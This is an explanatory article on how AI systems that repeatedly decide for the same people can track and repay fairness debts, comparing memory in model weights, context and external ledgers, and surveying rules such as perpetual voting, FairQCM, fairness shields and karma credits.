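# Keeping track of what an AI system owes: compensation learned in the model versus an external ledger

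## What is owed after a decision, and where can an AI system keep track of it?

Some AI systems repeatedly make decisions for the same people, such as which restaurant to book, whose request to handle first, or how to divide a scarce supply. A decision often leaves someone worse off than the others. Later decisions can make up for the loss, but only if there is a record of who lost out. That record can be kept in the AI model itself, in the text the model is currently reading, or in a separate database. The choice affects who can check the record and whether it outlasts the model.

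Suppose an assistant books a weekly dinner for three friends. Ana and Ben always want Thai food, Cleo always wants pizza, and no restaurant in town serves both, so any single booking will disappoint someone. If the assistant always follows the majority, Cleo never gets pizza. Over six weeks, it could instead book four Thai dinners and two pizza dinners, which gives each side a say in proportion to its numbers.

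The example is a smaller version of one in Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020), in which three of five friends prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Lackner's fair schedule has the group eating Indian 40% of the time, although French food would win each separate vote. The losers can also be the majority. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) describes a group in which a third of the members always agree on the same pizza place. The others all hate pizza but cannot agree on an alternative, so everyone eats pizza every week. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) gives an example that isn't about food, in which a university offers suitable programmes but is repeatedly left out of an AI system's answers.

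### Balances, debts and redress

A *stakeholder* is a person or group affected by the system's decisions. Here, the stakeholders are the three friends. The restaurants are also affected, so somebody has to decide whether to count them as stakeholders.

Showing that Cleo has lost out takes two numbers, one for how she has fared so far and one for her fair share. For the first, *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines a stakeholder status function, which takes the whole history of decisions and returns one number for each stakeholder. For the dinners, that number can be a count of the times each friend got the food they wanted. The fair share has to come from a rule. In Lackner's version, each person earns a credit for every decision, equal to the largest fraction of the group that agrees on some option that person likes. Ana and Ben each earn 2/3 of a dinner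 per week, and Cleo earns 1/3.

A stakeholder's *balance* is the gap between the two numbers, counted here as fair share minus actual outcomes:

balance = fair share so far − outcomes so far

After three Thai dinners, Cleo's fair share is 1 and she has had 0, so her balance is +1. Ana and Ben each have a fair share of 2 and have had 3, so each has a balance of −1. A *debt* is a balance in a stakeholder's favour that later decisions should reduce, and *redress* is a decision that reduces it. If the assistant books pizza in week four, Cleo's balance falls to 1/3 rather than zero, because her fair share has grown by another third. The *imbalance*, meaning the largest gap between any stakeholder's actual and fair share, also drops from 1 to 1/3. Unlike money owed between people, these balances need not sum to zero, because a Thai dinner pleases two people and a pizza dinner only one.

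The debt depends on the rule. Suppose the friends decide that everyone should get their wish equally often, the kind of test Alamdari and colleagues apply to children sharing doughnuts. Six dinners should then split three and three, so after three Thai dinners Cleo is one and a half dinners short. The bookings are the same under both rules, so a note that reads "one dinner owed to Cleo" is hard to use unless the rule is recorded with it.

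A debt of this kind arises from a pattern of decisions, which distinguishes it from a legal claim or a promise. Courts typically award damages where somebody has breached a legal duty and caused a loss. Nobody wronged Cleo, because Thai food was a defensible choice in each of the three weeks. A promise arises from words. If the assistant tells Cleo "pizza next Friday", she can expect that booking whatever her balance is by then. Pizza on the following Monday would reduce the debt but still break the promise. Anyone who has the past bookings, the friends' preferences and the rule can recalculate the balances, but somebody has to write a promise down because it doesn't appear in the bookings.

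### Temporal pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) brought the question to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Other researchers had called for pluralistic systems, which can represent many different human values. Klassen and colleagues pointed out that a sequence of decisions can do this where a single decision cannot. They used the term *temporal pluralism* for a system reflecting different stakeholders' values at different times.

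The simplest form of it would satisfy each stakeholder a fair fraction of the time. Klassen and colleagues relate this to the earlier notion of distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each kind of answer as often as the population would. For the dinners, such a model would pick Thai with probability 2/3 and pizza with probability 1/3, independently each week. It needs no record, and its choices match the right proportions on average, but it does not make up for past disappointments. After three Thai dinners in a row, the chance of pizza is still one in three, and Cleo has about a 9% chance of going six weeks without any.

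Klassen and colleagues proposed a more structured way to score a whole history, because some periods can matter more than others. A status function measures how each person has fared, a filter picks when to check, and an aggregation function combines the checks into one score. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends, the checks come after every ten restaurants, and the score is the product of everyone's counts at every check.

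In a smaller example with Ana, Ben and Cleo and a check after every three dinners, two schedules can end with the same counts but get different scores. If the assistant books Thai, Thai, Thai, pizza, Thai, pizza, the counts are 3, 3 and 0 at the first check and 4, 4 and 2 at the second, so the product of all six is 0. If it books Thai, pizza, Thai, Thai, pizza, Thai, the counts are 2, 2 and 1, then 4, 4 and 2, and the product is 128. With a single check at the end, both schedules would score 32. So a rule can set a deadline for redress as well as an amount.

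To score well, a system would generally have to remember something about the past, as Alamdari and colleagues had already worked out formally. Klassen and colleagues mention one learning method with an explicit memory, suggest turn-taking and queuing as models, and call for further work, but they do not compare places to keep that memory. At least one later paper, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), cites their work for a different concern, stakeholders whose values shift over time. Most of what researchers know about where to keep the memory comes from work on language models in general, and applying it to fairness debts is an inference.

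### Three places to keep a balance

A language model produces text by calculating repeatedly with a very large set of numbers called its *weights*. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. *Fine-tuning* changes them again by training a finished model on additional examples. Anything the model can state without looking it up, such as the fact that Thai curries often contain coconut milk, comes from the weights.

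The *context* is the text the model can read while it produces its current output, including the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the application, documents, and search results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as a working memory, distinct from the data used in training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* says that its flagship models hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can ask the model for a summary of everything so far and replace the original with it. This is called *compaction*, and the same tutorial warns that it may drop details.

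External storage is any file or database outside the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation explains that the model has no direct access to the files. It issues a request to view, create or edit one, the developer's application carries out the request on storage the developer controls, and the result comes back as text in the context. A *ledger* is an external record of past decisions and of the balances computed from them. It is stricter than a folder of notes, because it would hold six dated bookings with each friend's preference and the running balances, where a note might only read "Cleo has been patient about the Thai food". COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, worked partly in this way. Alamdari and colleagues mention that its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

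*AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides the memory of language models along the same lines, into parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the context window) and explicit external memory. For a balance, the practical differences are these:

| Where the balance sits | Who can read it | Who can change it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody directly; the numbers carry no labels | Whoever can train the model | During training or fine-tuning |
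| Context | The model and the operator; users, as far as the application shows it | Anyone whose text enters it: users, the operator, the model | With each message and at each compaction |
| Ledger | Whoever has access, which can include the stakeholders | The operator's program and anyone with permission to write | After each decision, if the program records it |

The model's weights are the worst place to keep track of what is owed. Unless somebody retrains the model between dinners, its weights are the same in week four as in week one, so they cannot record that Cleo lost again. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory methods, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate memory inside the model, which includes the weights, as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. They rate external memory strongest for tracing where an item came from, controlling access and logging deletions.

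Context consists of text, but compaction can make it harder to inspect. OpenAI's documentation describes the compacted item as encrypted, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If Cleo's balance survives only there, neither she nor the developer can look it up. Anthropic's compaction feature gives developers more control. According to its *Compaction* documentation, the default instruction asks the model to write down whatever would help it continue the task, and a developer can replace that with an instruction to keep every balance. Without such an instruction, balances may be left out to make room for other material. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept only 17% of the standing instructions they had planted.

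A balance kept in context also does not carry over to the next conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) advertised almost exactly the service that the three friends need, including help finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes. The assistant created no new memories from these chats. It could have read about earlier dinners within one long chat, but a group that opened a new chat each week would have started from nothing unless somebody typed in the history. Users could no longer start or join group chats from July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

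Notes kept outside the model are not necessarily a record that others can rely on. Users of Claude can read, correct and delete what the assistant has stored about them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but the audit log that organisations receive leaves out individual edits. A friend with access to such notes could erase Cleo's debt, and that log would not show it. The same page explains how to export old memories and paste them back in if some seem to be missing after a move to a newer memory system. An external file can stay unchanged through a *model update*, which here means any change of the model in use, from further fine-tuning to replacement by a different one, but the *successor model*, the one that takes over the decisions, may not act on what the file contains.

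### The disposition to compensate and the balances

Compensation has two ingredients, and they are easy to run together. One is a disposition: a general tendency to favour people who have lost out before. The other is the set of balances, which are particular facts about particular people and change with every decision. Lackner's formalism keeps them apart. A perpetual voting rule is a fixed function, and the history of decisions that goes into it grows by one entry each round. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, draws the same line for AI agents with a pair of equations, slightly simplified here:

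aₜ = π(xₜ, read(Mₜ); θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = write(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, reads from its memory Mₜ and takes an action aₜ, chosen by a policy π that depends on the weights θ. The memory is then updated with what happened, including the feedback oₜ. Only the memory has a time index, because the weights stay fixed from step to step. The weights can therefore store a disposition, which stays the same from week to week, but the balances change and so belong in M.

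The disposition can also be stored elsewhere, for example in a written instruction in the context or in ordinary program code that computes the choice from a ledger. A system uses *implicit compensation* when it makes up for past losses through its weights or context alone, with no separate record of balances. This may work well for a while, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish from a habit. A model that has learned to book pizza every third week will seem to be compensating Cleo until a snowstorm cancels one of the pizza dinners. A system that tracked balances would book pizza again soon afterwards, but a model following the habit would wait another three weeks.

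A model can have the disposition to compensate without the balances, in which case it will try to be fair to whoever lost last time but won't know who that was. If it has a complete ledger but no such disposition, it will read that Cleo is owed a dinner and still book Thai. A test can miss the difference if the tester supplies the balance. For example, if the prompt describes three lost dinners and the model then chooses pizza, the test has measured only the disposition.

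## Why does fairness over many decisions need memory?

Alamdari and colleagues use the running example of someone handing out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children, A, B and C. The children eat each doughnut straight away, so every decision starts with the same scene of one doughnut and three empty-handed children. But the fair choice depends on how many each child has already had. If A and B have had five each and C has had four, C should get the next one, whereas if B and C have had five each and A has had four, it should go to A.

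Researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Something is *Markovian* if the current state alone determines it. The best move in noughts and crosses is Markovian, because it depends on the marks on the board, not on the order in which the players made them. Fairness among the children is *non-Markovian*, because the fair decision can differ between two histories that end in the same state.

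Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same point for two stakeholders and a score that gives extra weight to whoever has less. The score is w₁ times the smaller total plus w₂ times the larger, with w₁ greater than w₂. If the totals so far are 10 and 2, giving the next unit to the second person makes the score 3w₁ + 10w₂. Giving it to the first makes the score 2w₁ + 11w₂, which is lower by w₁ − w₂. If the totals are 2 and 10 instead, giving the unit to the first person is better, although nothing else has changed.

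Some goals don't need a record. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on decisions with several objectives, shows that past totals don't matter when the score is linear, such as a plain sum. One more doughnut adds one to the sum no matter who eats it. An assistant that only maximised the number of satisfied friends could therefore work without memory, and would book Thai food for Ana and Ben every week.

### Measuring fairness at the end or along the way

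In the doughnut example, the status function U gives the number of doughnuts each child has had, and the aggregation function W turns these numbers into a single fairness score. W might return the smallest number, so that the score depends only on the worst-off child, or the product of all the numbers, which economists call *Nash welfare*. It might also return 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they are not.

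*Long-term fairness* is W(U(τ_T)), a single check at the end of the process, where τₜ is the history up to step t and T is the last step. *Periodic fairness* combines the results of checks made after every p steps, for example by adding them up. *Anytime fairness* is periodic fairness with p = 1, so there is a check after every step. *Bounded fairness* uses checks tied to events instead, such as the end of each dozen doughnuts.

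Two schedules for delivering vaccines show how the scores can differ. Both send 40,000 doses to each of two countries over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B, while the second sends 10,000 a month to each. If W is the smaller of the two countries' totals, the scores are:

| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
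|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A first | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Equal shipments | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

Both schedules score 40,000 on long-term fairness. The monthly checks add up to 60,000 for the first schedule and 100,000 for the second, so only a measure that includes the months in between can rank equal shipments higher.

Reducing each check to one number discards the information about who was behind. Suppose two children receive four doughnuts in the order A, B, A, B. A is ahead after the first and third doughnuts, and B never is. In the order A, B, B, A, each child is ahead once. The smaller count is 0, 1, 1, 2 in both cases, so a score built from it is the same for both orders. Alamdari and colleagues offer a score that differs between them. They define the unfairness to a person at one moment as that person's status minus the average status, which is the balance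 with its sign reversed if everyone's fair share is the average. They add this up over time for each person, square each sum, add the squares and negate the total. The first order scores −2 and the second scores 0, because each child's turn ahead cancels a turn behind.

### What a memory has to contain

The usual methods for finding good decisions assume that the current state contains everything relevant. To use them here, Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state. A *memory augmentation* consists of a finite set of memory states, a starting memory and an update rule μ:

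mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The new memory depends only on the old memory mₜ, the action aₜ and the state sₜ₊₁ that followed. In the doughnut example, the memory can be three counts that start at (0, 0, 0), and the rule adds one to the count of whoever just received a doughnut. The definition doesn't specify where the memory is stored, so a program could keep the counts in a ledger, or a language model could keep them in its context.

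A finite memory is enough to track the current status exactly when the status function is *value-regular*. This means that the function has only finitely many possible results and that, for each one, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can read the history one step at a time and detect whether it leads to that result. One theorem proves that this condition is sufficient, and a second proves that it is necessary. The proof of the first runs one such machine for each possible result and uses their combined states as the memory.

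If doughnuts are handed out forever, the counts can grow without limit, so they fail the first condition. A status that records only whether A and B have had the same number of doughnuts has two possible values, but it fails the second condition. A machine with 100 internal states would be in the same state for at least two of the 101 possible leads, from 0 to 100 doughnuts, that A could have over B, so it could not always detect when B had caught up.

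This limit applies to a memory of fixed size that has to work forever. For 24 doughnuts and three children there are only 2,925 possible sets of counts, and fourteen binary digits are enough to count to 10,000, so an ordinary database will not run out of room for balances like these.

Choosing well sometimes requires more than knowing everyone's status. If there is a check after every twelfth doughnut, the decision-maker also needs a counter that runs from 0 to 11 and then resets, to know how far away the next check is. If the process has a known end, the best choice may also depend on how many decisions remain.

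The memory can often be smaller than the full counts. Suppose the children have had 8, 6 and 9 doughnuts. Alamdari and colleagues tested three ways to store this:

- *Full* keeps the counts as they are, (8, 6, 9).
- *Min* subtracts the smallest count from each, which leaves (2, 0, 3).
- *Reset* goes back to zero whenever all counts are equal. If the children were last level at five each, it contains (3, 1, 4).

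If no child ever gets more than one doughnut ahead, Reset needs just seven memory states, because it only has to record which children have had a doughnut in the current round.

The short version can lose information that some rules need. Min keeps every difference between the children's counts, so it is enough for a rule based on differences. It is not enough for a rule based on proportions, because it cannot distinguish counts of 2 and 0, which are proportionally very unequal, from counts of 102 and 100, which are almost equal. A memory big enough for the next decision can also be too small for an inspection, since an auditor could not rebuild the past decisions from (2, 0, 3).

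### Training with memories that never occurred

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. One standard method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation x, counting later rewards slightly less. Adding a memory multiplies the number of situations. If a table stores the estimates for each situation separately, what the agent learns when the counts are (3, 1, 2) does not carry over to (4, 2, 3), even though the sensible decision is probably the same.

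Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem with an algorithm called FairQCM, short for Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories. They adapted it from an earlier method for agents whose rewards depend on the past. At each step:

1. The agent selects some memory states other than its real one.
2. It takes an action, and observes the next state and the reward.
3. For each alternative memory, it applies the update rule to the same action and the same next state, and calculates the reward that would have followed.
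4. It updates its estimates with the real experience and all the invented ones. Each Q(x, a) moves towards r + γ max Q(x′, a′), where r is the reward, γ is slightly below 1, x′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

For example, suppose the real counts are (3, 1, 2), C receives a doughnut, and the reward is the sum of ln(count + 1) over the three counts. The new counts are (3, 1, 3) and the reward is about 3.47. If the alternative memory was (4, 2, 3), the same doughnut changes it to (4, 2, 4) and the reward is about 4.32, so the agent learns about two situations from one doughnut.

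The method is sound because the memory does not affect what happens next in the world. A customer is equally likely to turn up whatever the counts are. If people who had received too little stopped coming, the invented experiences would be wrong unless the state already included that reaction. The agent must also select the alternative memories before it sees the outcome. If it invented extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues proved that FairQCM converges to the best possible policy when its estimates are stored in a table, under the usual conditions on learning rates and on how often the agent tries each action. The same technique could prepare a model for balances left by another model.

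### Explicit counts against a recurrent network

In the first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the server chooses who gets the doughnut. If that customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of logarithms from the example above, which is a form of Nash welfare. Small neural networks replaced the table of estimates, and the agents differed in memory and training:

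| Agent | Memory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Five counts | Real experience |
| Min | Counts minus the smallest | Real experience |
| Reset | Counts, back to zero when all are equal | Real experience |
| Recurrent network | 256 numbers, with no assigned meaning | Real experience |
| FairQCM | Five counts, as in Full | Real experience plus up to 32 invented ones per step |

A *recurrent network* passes a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. It learns how to update these numbers during training, without being programmed to count doughnuts. Because it has no separate record of balances, it is the closest thing in these experiments to implicit compensation. Alamdari and colleagues also included a hard-coded turn-taking policy and a random policy for reference.

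Each method ran ten times, with 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per run. FairQCM reached the highest Nash welfare of the agents that learned. The recurrent network did better than some of the agents with explicit counts, and it learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM also did best in a smaller version with three customers, twelve steps and a table of estimates.

The second experiment simulates a bank that grants one loan per step for 40 steps. Four possible applicants, in two groups, each apply with probability 0.9. An applicant's credit score is the probability of repaying. It starts at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other, rises by 0.1 after a repayment and falls by 0.1 after a default, but stays between 0.2 and 0.9. The fairness score is minus the difference between the two groups' loan totals, and the bank incurs a large penalty if it ends with a profit margin below 10%. FairQCM used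 the Min memory, which is enough because the fairness score depends only on a difference. It again beat Full, Min and the recurrent network, and the recurrent network again beat some of the explicit agents. All the agents reached the profit target. FairQCM kept its lead when Alamdari and colleagues randomized the size of the credit score changes.

FairQCM had the same record as Full in the first experiment and the same record as Min in the second, so its advantage must have come from training. An agent can have exact counts of who has received what and still choose badly because it has not learned to use them. A network without an explicit record can still do fairly well over 40 or 100 decisions.

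The ranking of the recurrent network against Full and Min is less certain because it was trained with different settings, which might have affected the order. Its learning rate was 20 times theirs in the doughnut experiment and 50 times theirs in the lending experiment, and it learned from larger batches of experience. These were also small networks that learned one task from scratch, so applying the result to a language model that reads past decisions in its context is an inference.

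### Longer histories

A system that serves the same people for years will make far more than a hundred decisions. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, tested what happens when totals keep growing. Their agent gives out two items per step among ten recipients. Two of the recipients always value the items highly, so the most efficient policy would keep favouring those two. They trained each version for a million steps, with episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. The agent with exact totals learned fair policies in episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory.

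The alternative they propose is to let the past fade:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person receives at step t, and γ is a number below 1. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Agents with faded totals still learned fair policies at every length. The best γ depended on the goal. A γ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but a score based only on the worst-off recipient needed 0.99, because that score responds to fewer of the agent's decisions.

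The exact totals were still correct at step 10,000, so the failure was in the learning. Kumar and Yeoh attribute it to the growing range of numbers the network has to handle. Subtracting the smallest total, as Min does, might also have kept the numbers small, but they did not test this.

Fading has a serious drawback for debts. With γ at 0.9 per week, a dinner that Cleo lost would count for half as much after about six and a half weeks, whether or not she had been to the pizza place since. In some cases, people may want fading. In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice receives everything for ten steps because she is the only participant. When Bob joins, a system that keeps full totals gives him everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. A rule that counted Bob's fair share only from the day he joined would solve this without shrinking any real debts.

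Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, instead calculate fairness over a chosen window of the history, in simulations of hiring and fraud detection. In a fixed-length window, a loss counts in full until it falls outside the window, then stops counting. The length matters because a process can be fair over a year but unfair in most months.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) takes up the idea of periodic fairness and keeps the record outside the decision-maker, in a separate program called a shield that watches each accept-or-reject decision and can overrule it. To compare acceptance rates in two groups, the shield needs four counters, which track how many people from each group have appeared and how many of them the system has accepted. After 100 decisions these counters have 176,851 possible combinations, compared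 with about 10⁶⁰ possible histories. For a fixed number of decisions, the shield keeps the gap between the two acceptance rates below a set limit in every run. A policy trained to maximise its expected score can be fair on average and still treat one group badly in a particular run.

When the checks repeat indefinitely, the guarantee is weaker because it holds only if neither group is too rare within a period. It is not known whether a minimum-cost shield exists in that case. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, conjectures that one exists but has no finite description. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses a gentler method, in which the chance of overruling a decision grows as the running average of past decisions moves away from its target. This keeps the average within a tolerated range with high probability and brings it to the target in the long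 run.

Siddique and colleagues tried something in between. They left a trained agent unchanged and added a second network that reads the running totals and raises the probability of actions that help whoever is behind. In a simulation of two endangered species, this produced more balanced populations than training the agent for fairness from the start. It helped much less in a simulation with four crops. Before the network was added, one agent harvested about 700 units in total but almost nothing of its least-harvested crop. Adding the network raised the total to 804 but left that crop at 0.03 units, whereas an agent trained for fairness harvested 483 units in total and 52 of its least-harvested crop. Access to the totals may have helped so little because the second network can only reweight actions that the original agent already takes with some probability.

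## How does a ledger change the next decision?

The simplest way to act on a ledger is to give more weight to the votes of people who have won less often. Lackner designed perpetual voting for groups that make one decision after another. Each person names every option they would accept, and the option whose supporters have the greatest total weight wins. In one of his rules, Perpetual PAV (proportional approval voting), the ledger records, for each person, the number s of past decisions in which an option they accepted won. Their next vote has weight 1/(1+s).

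With ties going to Thai, the rule books these nine dinners for the three friends:

| Week | Wins so far: Ana, Ben, Cleo | Weight for Thai | Weight for pizza | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | Thai |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Thai (tie) |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Pizza |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Thai |
| 5 | 3, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Thai (tie) |
| 6 | 4, 4, 1 | 2/5 | 1/2 | Pizza |
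| 7 | 4, 4, 2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | Thai |
| 8 | 5, 5, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Thai (tie) |
| 9 | 6, 6, 2 | 2/7 | 1/3 | Pizza |

The dinners repeat in the order Thai, Thai, pizza, so Cleo gets her fair share of one week in three. The balances return to zero every third week, and the imbalance never exceeds 2/3. If ties went to pizza, the order would be Thai, pizza, Thai, and the shares would be the same. If snow cancelled the pizza dinner in week three, the counts would not change, so the rule would book pizza in week four.

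Lackner proved that the rule gives exact shares when tastes never change and each person accepts only one option. Over n decisions for n people, each option wins as many times as it has supporters. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) gives the example of eight friends, five of whom want pizza and three curry. Out of every eight dinners, the rule picks pizza five times and curry three.

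Once tastes vary, no rule can guarantee everyone a fair share. Suppose eight people face three yes-or-no decisions, and each has a different combination of answers. Whatever the group decides, one person will disagree with all three outcomes. That person sided with half the group each time, so their fair share was 1.5 wins.

### What a count of wins leaves out

The count does not record when the wins happened. Suppose that for 20 weeks Cleo is happy with any restaurant, while Ana and Ben want different ones and take turns. Cleo has then won 20 times and the others ten times each. If Ana and Ben now both want Thai every week and Cleo wants pizza, the group will have 32 Thai dinners under this rule before her first pizza. Lackner and Maly later proved that every rule of this kind, whether it counts only wins or only losses, allows losing streaks of unlimited length.

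A rule called Perpetual Reset prevents such streaks by adding one to a person's weight after each loss and returning the weight to 1 after a win. Under this rule, nobody in a group of n people can lose 2n − 2 times in a row, so none of the three friends could lose four times in a row. However, Perpetual Reset does not always give groups their proportional share.

Decisions that everyone agrees on cause a different problem for Perpetual PAV. If the friends start with one dinner they all like, each has one win, and the rule then books three Thai dinners before the first pizza instead of two. After ten such dinners, it would book twelve Thai dinners first. An operator could therefore delay Cleo's turn by filling the ledger with decisions that nobody disputes.

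Lackner's Perpetual Quota avoids this by using the balance as the weight, with the share for the current decision included and negative balances counted as zero. A dinner that everyone likes adds one to each person's fair share and one to their wins, so the balances stay the same. For the three friends, the rule makes the same nine bookings as before. It also did best overall in Lackner's simulations, most of which had 20 people making 20 decisions. However, it too allows unlimited losing streaks. A lottery that ignored past decisions did worse than most of the rules that used them.

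Perpetual Consensus, another of his rules, limits losing streaks, gives proportional shares when preferences are fixed, and ignores unanimous decisions. Its weights are harder to calculate and explain, which matters if the people affected are supposed to check them.

### How often somebody has to lose

Kozachinskiy and colleagues asked how low a limit a rule can guarantee on each person's disappointments. If Ana and Cleo disagree every week, one of them must lose at least half the time, so the answer depends on how often people clash. They measure how often people clash with a *conflict number*, C. When each decision has two options, C is the most times any one pair of people had no acceptable option in common. With k options, the definition covers groups of up to k people.

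For T decisions with two options, some strategy limits each person to about √(T × C) disappointments, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k options, the bound is T^(1−1/k) × C^(1/k). If clashes between any particular people are rare, nobody needs to be disappointed more than a small fraction of the time, even if every decision disappoints somebody.

No method can improve the dependence on T, as an example with 200 people in two groups of 100 shows. In each decision, one member of the first group rejects option one, one member of the second group rejects option two, and everyone else accepts both, so either choice disappoints one person. After 10,000 decisions, every pair with a member from each group has clashed exactly once, so C is 1. There have been 10,000 disappointments among 200 people, so somebody has had at least 50, which is half of √10,000.

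The strategy behind the √(T × C) bound takes exponential time to find by brute force, which makes it impractical. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a practical rule with a weaker bound, which grows as T^(2/3) for two options. The rule multiplies a person's weight by a number slightly above 1 after every disappointment, then picks the option that adds least to the total weight. One person's weight can't exceed the total, so if the total grows slowly, nobody has lost very often. Simple majority voting has no such guarantee and can disappoint the same person in all T decisions, even when C is 1. A rule that always satisfies whoever has lost most can still disappoint someone in about half of the decisions.

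These bounds don't help the three friends, who clash every week. The practical rule would also give them different shares. If each disappointment multiplied a person's weight by 1.1, the friends would have eight Thai dinners and then alternate between pizza and Thai. Cleo would eventually get half the dinners, because the rule evens out losses between people regardless of how many share each taste.

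### Attention in rankings

The restaurants also have an interest in how an assistant ranks them, because most people look mainly at the top of a list. Two restaurants that suit a search almost equally well can therefore receive very different amounts of attention, and the gap grows with every search. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) proposed to *amortise* attention, which means matching it to relevance over a series of rankings, since it cannot match in each one.

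Their ledger has two totals for each restaurant i: the attention Aᵢ it has received and the relevance Rᵢ it has had in past searches. After each ranking, the system adds the new attention aᵢ, which depends on the position, and the new relevance rᵢ. The next ranking is the one that minimises

Σᵢ |(Aᵢ + aᵢ) − (Rᵢ + rᵢ)|

A restaurant's balance is the difference between its relevance and the attention it gets. The system lists restaurants in the order that leaves the smallest sum of the balances' absolute values.

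Suppose two restaurants, Lotus and Orchid, have relevance 0.52 and 0.48 in every search, and first place receives 0.7 of the attention and second place 0.3. In the first search, putting Lotus on top gives a total gap between attention and relevance of 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, and putting Orchid on top gives 0.44, so Lotus goes first. In the second search, putting Lotus on top again would raise the gap to 0.72. With Orchid on top, both restaurants have received 1.0 in total, against relevance of 1.04 and 0.96, so the gap is 0.08. Over many searches, Lotus comes first 55% of the time. If it always came first, after 100 searches it would have 70 units of attention for 52 units of relevance.

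Moving a less relevant result up makes the list slightly worse for the person searching, so Biega and colleagues set a minimum quality. They add up the results' relevance scores, giving less weight to lower positions, and require the new order to reach at least a fraction θ of the original order's total. By their formula, putting Orchid first retains about 98% of the quality, so the change would be allowed with a θ of 0.95 but not with 0.99. At 0.99, the debt to Orchid would grow by 0.18 with each search, even though the ledger recorded it perfectly.

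### What counts as a loss

A balance compares what people deserved with what they received, and both are open to dispute. In the rankings, the system measures what people deserve by its own predictions of relevance. If it wrongly gave Lotus 0.7 and Orchid 0.3, attention would match predicted relevance exactly with Lotus always on top, and the ledger would show no debt. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when there is reason to suspect the predictions. By that standard, the same rankings would leave Orchid short by 0.2 per search.

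Measures can also disagree when the facts are certain. Lackner compared a measure of whether people get their fair share of wins with a measure of whether they have equal influence. Each person who supports the winning option has an influence of 1 divided by the number of people who supported it. Suppose ten people make ten decisions, and in each one a different person disagrees with the other nine. If the lone dissenter always wins, everybody has the same influence, but each person wins only once when their fair share is 8.2 wins.

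Asking people how much each outcome matters to them isn't enough to decide between them. If Ana rates Thai food at nine and Cleo rates pizza at six, they may just be using the scale differently. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, note that such ratings have no common scale and that people have no incentive to report them honestly.

If a ledger keeps the original decisions and preferences as well as the balances, people can see how much would change under another measure, though they still have to agree on which one to use. Implicit compensation also involves treating some outcomes as worse than others, but without a stated measure that people could object to.

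### Credits and promises

Counting wins treats every dinner as equally important. Cleo might happily eat Thai food for months in exchange for pizza on her birthday. She can't arrange this with a count of wins, but she can with credits. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies a counter called *karma*, which rises when a person gives way and falls when they take the resource. When two people want the same thing, they bid karma for it.

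Suppose Ana and Cleo each have five karma credits, and the winner gives the loser the credits she bid. On her birthday Cleo bids three and Ana bids one, so Cleo wins and they eat pizza. Cleo now has two credits and Ana has eight, which will help Ana when she cares more about the choice. People can earn karma only by giving way, so having more money gives no advantage. Elokda and colleagues proved that a stable pattern of bidding exists, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In simulations, the results could be efficient and fair over time if people cared enough about the future. Food banks in the United States already use a similar system to bid for donated food.

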